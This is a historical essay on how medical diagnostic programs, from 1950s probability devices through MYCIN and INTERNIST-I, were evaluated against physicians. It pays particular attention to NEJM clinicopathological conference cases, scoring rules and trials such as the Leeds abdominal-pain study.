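# How medical AI has been tested against expert diagnosticians, from INTERNIST-I to large language models

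## Case conferences and how a diagnosis is scored

Since the late 1950s, researchers have compared diagnostic computer programs with physicians on the same cases. A user enters a patient's findings (symptoms, signs and test results), and the program returns diseases that might explain them. Early programs used probability tables. Expert systems such as INTERNIST-I used knowledge that specialists had written down, and today's large language models (LLMs) learn from a very large body of text and answer in ordinary language. The test cases have changed much less than the programs. Many come from one series, the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has printed for more than a century.

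Physicians and programs both produce a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The physician and historian Scott Podolsky gives the example of chest pain in Russell Museum's *Shop talk heard ’round the World* (2025), a short history of the Case Records. The pain may come from the heart, from a clot in the arteries of the lung or from the esophagus. The heart moves to the top of the list if the pain starts when the patient climbs stairs and stops when he rests, and the esophagus does if it starts when he lies down after a large meal. The university textbook *Clinical Reasoning* includes the most serious candidates along with the most likely, so a careful physician keeps the clot on the list until something rules it out.

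### The clinicopathological conference

A clinicopathological conference (CPC) is a teaching session in which a physician reasons aloud about a real case before anyone reveals the confirmed diagnosis. The patient's doctors first present the history and initial test results. An invited expert who had no part in the patient's care, called the discussant, then works step by step through the diseases that could explain the case (the differential diagnosis) and chooses the most likely one. In the classic form, a pathologist then gives the confirmed diagnosis, based on an autopsy or on tissue that a surgeon removed. The journal prints the case together with the discussant's reasoning, even when the discussant was wrong.

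In the early years, medical students offered their own diagnoses before the expert spoke. One student asked Richard Cabot, the internist who founded the conferences, whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia. "That's a good idea: I never thought of it," Cabot replied, and the autopsy showed the student was right.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* dates Cabot's teaching exercise to 1900 and the start of journal publication to 1924, while the Russell Museum gives 1910 and 1923. Niebyl's 1967 Yale medical thesis, *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences*, resolves most of the disagreement. Walter Cannon, a Harvard medical student, proposed in the late 1890s that students learn from real cases. Cabot took up the idea with printed case histories in weekly classes, and in 1910 he added the autopsy report. So the case teaching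 seems to date from 1900, and the conference that ends with a pathologist's answer from 1910.

Cabot sold the records by subscription from 1915, sending four a week to roughly 800 subscribers. In 1923 the records moved to the Boston Medical and Surgical Journal, which later became NEJM. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, collected all 7,102 conferences the journal had published up to February 2025, the earliest dated October 25, 1923.

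By 2002 laboratory tests and imaging had become so good that fewer cases stumped physicians, and the editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment. Their discussants know the diagnosis in advance, so anyone who uses the series as a test of diagnosis has to exclude these cases. Of the 409 conferences from January 2015 to February 2025, Buckley and colleagues kept the 377 with a section headed "Differential Diagnosis".

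### Why testers use these cases, and how the cases mislead

*Clinical Case Discussions*, a paper about a teaching format for medical students, recommends the Case Records for reasons that also make them suitable for testing programs. The patients are real, the cases are complex and have many possible diagnoses, the text contains enough data for a teacher to release it in stages, and an experienced clinician's reasoning is included. With little extra work, a tester also gets a confirmed diagnosis and a physician baseline (the result of physicians given the same case as the program), because the discussant has already attempted the case.

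The first problem is the choice of patients. Niebyl observed that uncommon disorders may appear in the conferences as often as common ones, so a discussant cannot rely on probability alone. For the same reason, a program gains little from data on how often each disease really occurs, and one that covers many rare diseases looks better than it would in a general clinic. Diseases that leave no visible mark on tissue rarely appear, because the format depends on a pathologist. Between 96% and 99% of the cases in Niebyl's three sample years had an anatomical lesion.

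The program also reads a finished case, in which someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen what to report and written it up in order. It therefore doesn't have to work out what to ask. Buckley and colleagues call the cases highly curated and dense with information, but that does not make them easy. Arjun Manrai, the senior researcher on the same project, told Caruso in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that they are "filled with distractions and red herrings".

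Much of the testing is over, too, by the time the discussant speaks. Some case histories end by saying that the doctors carried out a diagnostic procedure, which hints that a procedure can reveal the answer. The discussant also knows that the patient has died or had an operation. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes a test that reduced this advantage by giving the models only the opening section of each case, from the first physician to speak. The paper argues that a correct diagnosis is most useful at that point, when it can still guide the choice of further tests.

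The physician baseline is also flawed, because discussants aim to teach as well as diagnose, while a program in a test only has to diagnose. Benjamin Castleman, a pathologist who edited a collection of the conferences, wrote in 1960 that pinpointing the diagnosis mattered less than a logical and instructive analysis. He thought that if the true answer was nearly unattainable and the discussant had dealt well with the practical problems, "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong".

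### How often the discussants were right

The hospital describes its guest physicians as frequently correct and occasionally wrong, but Niebyl's count is less favorable. She reviewed every diagnostic conference from 1922, 1942 and 1962 and rated an answer correct only if all of the discussant's major diagnoses were right. She rated it partly correct if some of them were right, or if the discussant identified only the site or only the nature of a disease.

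| Year | Cases | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 154 | 110 (71%) | 25 (16%) | 19 (12%) |
| 1942 | 105 | 43 (41%) | 19 (18%) | 43 (41%) |
| 1962 | 86 | 36 (42%) | 23 (27%) | 27 (31%) |

The drop after 1922 probably reflects changes in the conferences more than changes in the doctors. Three men, including Richard Cabot, discussed most of the 1922 cases, and in many of these they heard the surgeon's findings partway through and could use them in the rest of the discussion. Some of the 1922 cases would also have looked straightforward by the 1960s. In 1942 and 1962, the discussants changed from case to case, and the conferences felt more like an examination.

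Niebyl also suspected that discussants had come to rely too much on laboratory and X-ray evidence. In the heart and lung cases of 1962, discussants who relied mainly on such evidence were right in 2 of 12 cases, while those who relied on the history and physical examination were right in 8 of 16. But the numbers are small, and in 1942 the discussants who relied mainly on tests did slightly better. Physicians also tend to turn to tests when the history and examination don't settle the diagnosis, so that group would include more of the harder cases anyway.

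Experts got about 40% of the conference cases right, but those cases were much harder than the average autopsy, so the scores don't measure everyday practice. Niebyl cites a Danish series of 1,000 autopsies in which 79.7% of the clinical diagnoses were correct, and a Washington series of 1,106 in which only 6% were incorrect. Eminent experts also got conference cases wrong, including Arnold Relman, NEJM's editor for many years, whose misdiagnosis the journal published in 1978. The 1982 test of INTERNIST-I also included a comparison with discussants, and the program performed about as well as the hospital's own clinicians.

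### How a discussant gets to an answer

In 1982 David Eddy and Charles Clanton described a model of how discussants solve these cases. *When Not to Operate on Acute Cases* (Alius, Serban and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the model as six steps, which can be illustrated with an invented patient. A 61-year-old woman has had a low fever for six weeks and has lost weight. Her doctor hears a new heart murmur, and her blood tests show anemia with low iron.

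1. The physician groups findings that seem to share a cause. Here the fever and weight loss go together, as signs of a long illness.
2. The physician picks a pivot, which the medical website CLOSLER defines as a specific finding that frames the differential diagnosis. Fever with a new murmur is a good one, since far fewer diseases cause it than cause weight loss.
3. The physician lists diseases that fit the pivot: bacterial infection of a heart valve (endocarditis), rheumatic fever, lupus, a benign tumor inside the heart.
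4. Pruning follows. The physician compares each disease with the findings one by one and drops those that fit badly.
5. The physician selects one of the survivors, say subacute bacterial endocarditis, the slow form of the infection.
6. Validation means checking that choice against every finding in the case. The low iron fits poorly. It suggests slow bleeding, perhaps from a tumor in the bowel, and some of the bacteria that infect heart valves can enter the blood through just such a tumor. The woman has colon cancer as well.

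At the fifth step, a physician on a ward could order another test to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, but a discussant has to choose using only the information in the written case. Alius and colleagues add that clinicians who recognize a familiar pattern may skip the last three steps, which in this case would mean missing the cancer.

Niebyl had sorted the discussants' mistakes fifteen years earlier, and her categories fit these steps rather well. She examined 97 heart and lung cases across the three years, and the discussants got 49 of them wholly or partly wrong. In 14 cases they never mentioned the right disease. In 10 they mentioned it but wrongly ruled it out, as when one discussant dismissed tuberculosis because the patient's skin tests were negative. In 22 they discussed the possible diseases but could not tell which was the right one, and in 3 they named the right disease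 but added a wrong one. Niebyl thought computers could reduce the first two kinds of mistake. She expected that a program could remind physicians of diseases they had overlooked, and that one built as a flow chart, with strict criteria for each diagnosis, would drastically cut the number of diseases they wrongly ruled out. She also expected that a machine that suggests many diseases would tempt physicians to add diagnoses the patient does not have.

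### Scoring an answer

Which of two programs does better on a case can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose both are given the invented case, where the confirmed diagnoses are subacute bacterial endocarditis and colon cancer. Program A lists lymphoma, tuberculosis and lupus in the first three places and subacute bacterial endocarditis fourth, but none of its ten entries mentions the colon. Program B lists colon cancer first and "bloodstream infection from an unknown source" second, but none of its entries mentions the heart valve.

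Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is listed first, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first ten. Both measures assume that each case has one correct diagnosis. When a patient has two, the tester must either choose one as the main diagnosis or accept both as correct. Giving credit per disease avoids this choice by counting how many of the patient's diseases appear on the list, but a patient with five diseases then counts five times as much toward the total as a patient with one.

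The Bond score, named after a 2012 study of diagnosis programs by William Bond and colleagues, instead grades how close a list comes to the correct diagnosis. A list earns 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 for something related that might have helped, 2 for something related that probably would not have, and 0 if nothing on it comes close; there is no grade of 1. For the infected valve, "acute bacterial endocarditis", the faster form of the same infection, would earn a 4. Program B's bloodstream infection would earn a 3, because a physician who suspected it would order blood cultures, a step toward the correct diagnosis. "Influenza" might earn a 2, and an overactive thyroid would earn a 0.

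| Scoring rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1, endocarditis as the main diagnosis | Miss | Miss |
| Top-1, either disease accepted | Miss | Hit |
| Top-10, endocarditis as the main diagnosis | Hit | Miss |
| Credit per disease | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Bond score for endocarditis | 5 | 3 |

Program A scores higher under two of the rules, Program B scores higher under one, and they tie under the other two. Averages can also hide differences that would matter to a physician. A program that scores 4 on Bond's scale in each of ten cases has the same mean as one that gives eight perfect answers and fails completely on two.

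The scoring rule also changes the physicians' results. By Niebyl's strict standard, the discussants were right in 48 of the 97 heart and lung cases, or 49%. If they had submitted lists of ten diagnoses, most of the 22 cases in which they could not decide between rival diagnoses would have counted as correct, as would the 3 with an extra diagnosis, raising their score to roughly 75%. Comparing a program's top-10 score with a physician's single final answer therefore favors the program, especially since none of the rules in the table deducts points for wrong entries.

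A grader also has to decide whether two names mean the same disease. Physicians did this in the older studies. For CPC-Bench, a large test collection built from the conferences, Buckley and colleagues instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It checks whether a ranked list of ten diagnoses includes the final diagnosis, and at what rank. On 1,467 lists that physicians had already graded, the judge agreed with them 86% of the time. Many of the disagreements are presumably near misses, which Bond's middle grades distinguish but a hit-or-miss rule does not.

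## Diagnosis by probability and by rules, 1954 to 1979

In 1954 F. A. Nash, a London physician, described one of the first mechanical aids to differential diagnosis, which worked rather like a slide rule. A board listed diseases from top to bottom, and each symptom had a strip with a mark level with every disease that can cause it. The user laid the strips for the patient's symptoms side by side and looked for a disease with an unbroken row of marks.

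In 1958 Martin Lipkin and James Hardy did something similar for blood diseases with edge-punched cards. In such a system, each disease has a card with holes along the edge, one for each finding, and the maker cuts a hole open into a notch if the disease produces that finding. The user pushes a needle through the stack at the hole for "enlarged spleen" and lifts it, and the cards with a notch there drop out. The user repeats this with the dropped cards for each of the patient's other findings, and the cards that drop last show the diseases that fit all the findings. But the method doesn't account for how common each disease is, and a single mistaken finding can exclude the correct one.

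Both devices also needed the patient's history as a set of standardized items. Physicians had already begun to collect it that way, according to *Don't Mind Me* (Cummings, 2024), a review of Andrew Lea's history of the period, *Digitizing Diagnosis*. In the 1940s and 1950s, some gave patients paper questionnaires so that busy doctors would not have to take a full history. The answers were much less uniform than they had hoped, especially abroad, because of translation and cultural differences.

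### Ledley and Lusted: logic first, then probability

In July 1959 Robert Ledley, of George Washington University's engineering school, and Lee Lusted, of the University of Rochester, published "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis" in *Science*. Fieschi and Gouvernet, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, consider it the most important article on the subject from before 1960. Ledley and Lusted split diagnosis into stages. The first uses logic to rule out diseases, and combinations of diseases, that the patient cannot have. The next uses probability to rank the rest, and the last weighs the possible treatments by how good or bad their results would be.

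They wrote the logical stage as a formula, E → (G → f): if the medical knowledge E is true, then the patient's findings G imply the diagnosis f. A small case shows how it works. Take two diseases and two symptoms, and a patient who has symptom 1 but not symptom 2. There are four possibilities: neither disease, disease 1 alone, disease 2 alone, or both. Suppose medical knowledge consists of these rules:

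- Anyone with either symptom has at least one of the diseases.
- Disease 1 alone always causes symptom 2.
- Disease 2 always causes symptom 1, and on its own it never causes symptom 2.

The first rule excludes the possibility that the patient has neither disease. The second excludes disease 1 alone, because the patient would then have symptom 2. Disease 2 alone and both diseases together remain possible, and logic isn't enough to decide between them.

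Bayes' rule gives the probability of each remaining diagnosis. It combines how common the diagnosis is before anyone looks at the patient (the prior) with how often it produces the patient's findings (the likelihood). In Ledley and Lusted's example, 25 of every 1,000 people have disease 2 alone, and all of them show this patient's pattern of symptoms. Another 15 have both diseases, and two-thirds of them, or 10, show the same pattern. Of the 35 people with these symptoms, 25 have disease 2 alone and 10 have both, so the probabilities are about 71% and 29%.

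The same symptoms can lead to a different diagnosis in a different place. If 60 people per 1,000 had both diseases, 40 of them would show the pattern, and "both" would move to the top of the list. Ledley and Lusted therefore treated likelihoods and priors differently, as Fieschi and Gouvernet explain. The likelihoods depend on the diseases and should be much the same everywhere, so a textbook could supply them. The priors depend on the region, the season and the kind of patient a doctor sees, so each practitioner would have to estimate them and keep them up to date.

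Fieschi and Gouvernet also point out that the scheme treats symptoms as simply present or absent, though many measurements have no natural cutoff. It becomes hard to apply when a patient has several diseases at once, because 33 diseases, each present or absent, make more than eight billion combinations. They consider the most serious gap to be that the scheme takes in all the findings together, so it doesn't help a doctor decide what to ask next. They link this partly to the computers of the time, which processed jobs in batches and could not interact with the user.

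### Did the 1959 paper propose a benchmark?

Recent papers on LLMs trace the practice of testing programs on difficult published cases back to Ledley and Lusted. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues write in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026) that the two men "advocated for case-based benchmarks as an evaluation standard". Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), went further and credited Ledley and Lusted's 1959 paper with introducing complex diagnostic cases as the gold standard for evaluating medical computing systems.

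The 1959 paper doesn't support either version. Ledley and Lusted mention the NEJM cases only as the source of their illustrations, which they chose and simplified after studying many of the journal's exercises. They ran no test and didn't propose a set of cases for others to use in one. They invented the probabilities in their examples.

Ledley and Lusted's companion papers don't seem to fill the gap. None of the three abstracts mentions a benchmark, though an abstract can omit things. *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (1959) comes closest. It notes that few studies had appeared and that much work remained in trying the methods "under practical conditions", a call for testing that points more toward clinics than toward printed cases. The abstract of *Computers in Medical Data Processing* (1960) covers making decisions in sequence and storing and recalling medical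 records, and that of *The Use of Electronic Computers in Medical Data Processing* (1960) lists the advantages computers might bring.

Developers tested the best-known diagnostic programs of the 1960s and 1970s on patients, usually from their own hospitals, rather than on the NEJM conferences. These programs are exceptions to Brodeur and colleagues' statement that every kind of diagnosis generator, from "primitive Bayesian systems" onward, was tried on the conferences.

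### Two tests in 1961

Lipkin moved from cards to a computer with a team that included the hematologist Ralph Engle and the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin. In *Digital Computer as Aid to Differential Diagnosis* (1961), Lipkin, Engle and colleagues stored the symptoms, signs and laboratory results characteristic of 20 blood diseases and compared them with the records of 49 hospital patients whose diagnoses were already known. The computer printed a differential diagnosis for each patient. If the record contained everything required to diagnose a disease, the printout also gave a "positive diagnosis"; otherwise it listed further tests.

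The program reached a positive diagnosis in 28 of the 49 cases, and all 28 matched the hospital's. In 13 it indicated that more data were needed, and in 6 that the existing data should be re-examined. The abstract does not account for the other two cases. The design nearly guaranteed the perfect agreement because, as Lipkin and colleagues note, the method could not return a wrong positive diagnosis if the hospital's data were correct. The share of patients whose records were complete enough for the program to reach a diagnosis, 57%, is probably more informative. No physicians worked through the same cases.

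Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City made that comparison in a field where surgery or a catheter in the heart would reveal the right answer. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) applied Bayes' rule to congenital heart disease. Its table had 33 rows, one for each diagnosis (including "normal"), and 50 columns of findings, such as the patient's age group, a blue tinge to the skin, and the timing and place of a heart murmur. Each cell contained the share of patients with that diagnosis who had that finding. The numbers came from published series and from 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory. When a defect had too few patients to count, the group estimated the numbers from how the defect affects the heart.

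A physician ticked the findings on a checklist, and the computer multiplied. For each diagnosis it took the prior, then the probability of every finding the patient had, then one minus the probability of every finding the patient lacked. It divided each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results added up to 100%, and printed every diagnosis above 1%. Warner and colleagues give a small example with two diseases and a patient who has findings 1 and 3 but not finding 2:

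| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Finding 1 present | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Finding 2 absent | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Finding 3 present | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.246 |
| Probability | 2% | 98% |

Absent findings could change the diagnosis. For one adult patient, a calculation that used only the findings he had favored tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When the computer also counted the findings he lacked, the probability of isolated narrowing of the outflow to the lungs rose to 83% and that of tetralogy fell to 11%. Surgery confirmed isolated narrowing. Its probability would have been 97% if the patient had not reported trouble breathing when lying flat, which is rare in that condition.

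Warner and colleagues compared the program with three experienced cardiologists on 36 patients. They report that the program's first choice agreed with the confirmed diagnosis "at least as often as" the first choices of the cardiologists, who had the same information. They give no counts for the program or the cardiologists, and they admit that 36 cases are too few to measure accuracy. They thought the equation itself needed no test because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, so any wrong answer would have to come from bad numbers in the table or bad observation of the patient.

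### Independent findings

Bayes' rule does follow from the definition of conditional probability, but that last argument overlooks an assumption needed for the multiplication: among patients with the same disease, having one finding must not make another more or less likely. Without this assumption, the makers would need a separate probability for every combination of findings in every disease, and with 50 findings no hospital could see enough patients to estimate them all.

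Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails. In congenital heart disease, it occurs in the same patients as severe cyanosis, the blue tinge caused by too little oxygen. Suppose two diseases are equally common, and severe cyanosis is four times as frequent in the first as in the second. The odds that a patient with severe cyanosis has the first disease are then 4 to 1, an 80% chance. Clubbing adds no information because it comes with the cyanosis, but a program that listed it separately would multiply the odds by four again, giving 16 to 1, or a 94% chance.

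Warner and colleagues saw the problem and made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis. They also wrote special instructions for findings that exclude one another, such as the three age groups. This kind of repair requires somebody who knows the diseases well to check the list for overlaps, and any that person misses will remain.

Researchers disagreed about how much harm the remaining overlaps do. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reviewed 58 tested programs, 60% of which used a method based on Bayes' rule. It cites Norusis and Jacquez, who argued in 1975 that even small dependencies between symptoms substantially increase wrong diagnoses. But when Croft ran ten statistical methods on the same data in 1972, their accuracy varied by only 13 percentage points, which he considered minor compared with the effect of other factors. These results can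 both be right. In the clubbing example, double counting makes the program much too confident but leaves the first disease at the top of the list, so top-1 accuracy would not reveal the error.

### Abdominal pain at Leeds

The largest tests of Bayes' rule dealt with acute abdominal pain, a problem researchers would also use to test LLMs half a century later. F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose it because it is common, most patients fall into a few categories, and an operation often shows which diagnosis was right. Hasman, in a commentary on the study, calls it a "controlled prospective unselected real-time comparison", meaning that de Dombal's team took patients as they came in, and the program and the doctors both gave their diagnoses before anyone knew the correct one.

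Between January and December 1971, the researchers followed 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit with pain that had begun within the past week. The registrar (a surgeon in the middle years of training) examined each patient, and the researchers entered his first findings into the computer. They kept the result from the surgical team so it could not influence treatment.

| Who made the diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
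|---|---|---|
| House surgeon, the most junior grade | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |

The program outperformed the senior clinicians mostly at telling appendicitis from "non-specific" pain, which has no apparent cause and needs no operation. It correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the clinicians diagnosed 75. It misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis 6 times, and the clinicians did so 27 times. Because of the clinical team's mistakes, surgeons opened the abdomens of twenty-odd patients and found nothing to treat, and six patients with appendicitis, first diagnosed with non-specific pain, waited more than eight hours for an operation.

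Some features of the design worked against the program. Senior clinicians often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted eight patients as failures although their conditions were not among the program's seven categories, and two more although the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Other features helped the program. It had to choose among seven answers, while a doctor could name any condition. Almost half the patients (149 of 304) had non-specific pain, so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 49%. The program also relied on a trained surgeon to examine the patients and obtain the findings, which it could then weigh better than he could.

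The Leeds program took its probabilities from real patients, which improved its accuracy. Rogers and colleagues report a second Leeds study in which the same kind of program scored 91.1% with probabilities from case records and 82.2% with clinicians' estimates. The lower score is close to what the senior clinicians achieved unaided. The doctors seem to have known which findings pointed to which disease, but they had a poor idea of how often each one occurs.

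### Why did the doctors improve?

De Dombal's team continued the trial until August 1972, by which time it had 552 patients. The clinicians unexpectedly improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons did far fewer needless operations. After the trial ended, both figures rose back toward their original levels.

A much larger study then examined whether other hospitals could get the same benefit and what caused it. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centers. They compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had a structured form for recording findings and a small computer that ran the program. The first doctor to see the patient was right in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the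 later period. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could easily explain.

At four of the centers, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to measure the effect of each part of the package. At baseline, 45.7% of initial diagnoses were correct. Accuracy reached 56.7% among doctors who used only the form, which made junior doctors ask every question, and 64.8% among those who also used the computer, which applied Bayes' rule. When doctors also received regular feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged 68% or more. The form therefore accounts for 11 points of the improvement and the computer for about 8, and a statistical analysis also gave the two roughly equal shares.

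Even the improvement attributed to the computer may be partly due to motivation. Adams and colleagues thought it "facile" to attribute it all to the machine, because the whole package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work properly. That would also explain why the gains at Leeds faded after the trial ended. Part of the improvement also came from doctors leaving the diagnosis blank much less often during the test period, since a blank counted as an error. However, the number of definite but wrong diagnoses fell too.

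The form looks less effective in a later Swedish study. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) covers 3,073 patients with acute abdominal pain whom doctors at Mora Hospital examined between 1997 and 2000, using a structured form but no diagnostic program. The preliminary diagnosis was correct in 54% of these patients, compared with 58% of 790 patients in 1996, before the form was introduced. Both studies compared different periods without assigning the form at random, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the figures. But it seems unlikely that a form alone improves diagnosis much if nobody checks the results and reports them back.

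The program was less accurate outside Leeds. In the British study, its first choice was correct in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases with a known final diagnosis, compared with 91.8% at Leeds in 1971. Doctors had skipped the program when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, but including those cases would have raised its accuracy only to a little over 70%. Junior doctors now supplied the findings instead of registrars, and the probabilities came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. Rogers and colleagues cite similar declines in studies of psychiatric programs, where statistical methods lost accuracy on new patients from the same population and lost more on patients from a different one. They complain that many developers had nevertheless reported accuracy on the same patients whose data they had used to build the program.

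Doctors' willingness to use such programs was a separate problem. Andrew Lea's *Digitizing Diagnosis* (2023) quotes Stephen Yarnall and Richard Kronmal's 1966 explanation: physicians disliked having their methods systematized, the programs made more work for no immediate gain, and some doctors feared that an impersonal machine would spoil their relations with patients or even replace them. Engle, from the blood-disease team, came to worry more about the opposite reaction. He thought that "the aura of finality and correctness of the computer" would be hard for some physicians to resist, and that a single printed answer hid the uncertain choices the program's makers had made. Neither fear came true to any great extent in the British study. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, 5% disapproved of the system on principle and 30% found it time-consuming on busy shifts, while 94% wanted it more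 widely available. Adams and colleagues saw no sign that doctors had come to trust the computer uncritically.

### Why the programs stayed in narrow fields

Rogers and colleagues wrote their review for the US Navy, which wanted a program for the medical corpsmen on submarines. A corpsman is the only person aboard with medical training, and he may have to deal with any disease. Only two of the 58 programs in the review attempted a wide range of diseases. Another 35 dealt with diseases from just three of the 17 classes in the international classification: mental disorders, digestive diseases, and a class of hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases.

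Accuracy was one reason, and it depended less on the method than on how many diseases the program had to tell apart and how similar they were. Five programs that sorted patients by thyroid function, most of them into three groups, scored between 85% and 97%. Six programs for abdominal pain, with four to eight possible diagnoses, scored between 49% and 92%. A developer could also improve the score by using broader categories. The thyroid programs did well at deciding how active the gland was, but programs did very poorly when they had to name the specific disorder.

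Getting enough data was another obstacle. Warner's table needed 1,650 numbers for one group of heart defects, and some of them were already educated guesses. A table for general medicine would have needed hundreds of times as many, most of them for diseases that any single hospital rarely sees. The assumption that findings are independent would also have become harder to check as the number of findings grew.

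Warner's calculation also required each patient to have exactly one of the listed diseases. That is tolerable for patients whom a cardiologist has already sent to a heart laboratory, but many patients on a general ward have two or three diseases. Somebody must also decide whether a patient falls within a narrow program's scope. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) took the Leeds method from the surgical ward to the emergency department in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*. Of the 1,537 patients who arrived with apparent acute abdominal pain, the researchers had to exclude 341 (22%) because the pain had lasted more than a week, came from another condition or wasn't there at all. INTERNIST-I, begun in the early 1970s to cover all of internal medicine, would have to do without probability tables of this kind.

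### MYCIN and the blinded judges

*Digital Futures Past* (2019), a historical essay in NEJM, describes a disagreement among researchers over whether computers should copy the way master physicians make diagnoses. MYCIN, an expert system for serious infections that Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, took the copying approach. Its knowledge base consisted of several hundred if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. A rule might be that if a bacterium has a certain shape and staining and the patient has a certain weakness, there is moderately strong evidence that it is a particular organism.

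A specialist rated the strength of the evidence with a number called a certainty factor, so the makers did not have to count cases. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second raised the total by its own factor times the remaining gap to 1. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for instance, combine to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Two rules based on overlapping findings would still count the same evidence twice, much as Bayes' rule does. MYCIN worked backward from its goal, asking the user only for facts that some relevant rule required. It could also show the rules behind its advice, which addressed one complaint about the probability programs, but it was as narrow as they were.

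MYCIN's makers first tested it on blood infections. The results were hard to interpret because the specialists who judged the test knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed the next test to address both problems. The task was to choose drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism, so the test measured the choice of treatment rather than a list of diagnoses.

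A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the files of a county hospital, including one to three cases of viral meningitis and at least one each of bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The people could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. Yu and colleagues added the treatment the patient had actually received as a tenth prescription, put all ten into the same format, shuffled them and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions who had published on meningitis. These judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, they first wrote down their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative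 or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better (of 80) | Cases with approval from most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patient's own physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
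| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest approval rate of the ten prescribers, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. The differences among the ten were larger than chance would produce, but much of the spread came from the resident and the student. MYCIN received two more approvals than the best faculty member, out of 80 ratings each, and all the ratings were based on the same ten patients.

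The results for the patients' own physicians show that two of the columns measure different things. These physicians never missed a treatable organism, but they did this by prescribing several broad drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough. If the test had measured only whether the treatment covered the organism, they would have tied with MYCIN. Using judges is a good idea because they could also consider unnecessary drugs and their side effects.

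But the judges disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges on the national panel. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the organism was known and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so MYCIN's treatment did not win a majority. In another case, most of the judges agreed with its choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rejected it. Yu and colleagues suspected that the judges would have agreed more often if the cases had been more routine, since in six of the ten the first examination of the spinal fluid had shown no organisms and everyone was relying on the clinical picture.

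At a clinicopathological conference, every diagnosis is marked against the autopsy. The eight experts who judged MYCIN had no such single answer, so a prescriber who disagreed with some of them may have been wrong or may have belonged to a different school. No prescriber in this test could have scored near 100% without guessing what each judge preferred. MYCIN's 65% would look poor by itself. It looks good only because Stanford's own specialists, three of whom had the credentials to sit on the panel, did no better under the same blinded grading. With eight different judges, one of those specialists might well have finished first.

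## How INTERNIST-I reached a diagnosis

Jack Myers chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970, and the best clinicians in the country brought him cases they could not solve. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gives two reasons for turning to computers when he stepped down. Internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know. Busy doctors also missed diagnoses, particularly unusual ones, because the right disease never occurred to them, even when they knew all the relevant facts.

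A narrow program can't help much with such oversights, because someone must first decide that the patient falls within its scope. In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople (1982) argues that doctors mostly need a consultant when they can't tell which diseases to compare, for example because a patient has two diseases and their findings are mixed together.

Neither Myers nor Harry Pople, the project's computer scientist, knew anything about the other's field, so Myers worked through dozens of clinicopathological conferences for Pople, explaining every step. Myers compared the experience to psychoanalysis. The program's method therefore came partly from the same kind of case that was later used to test it.

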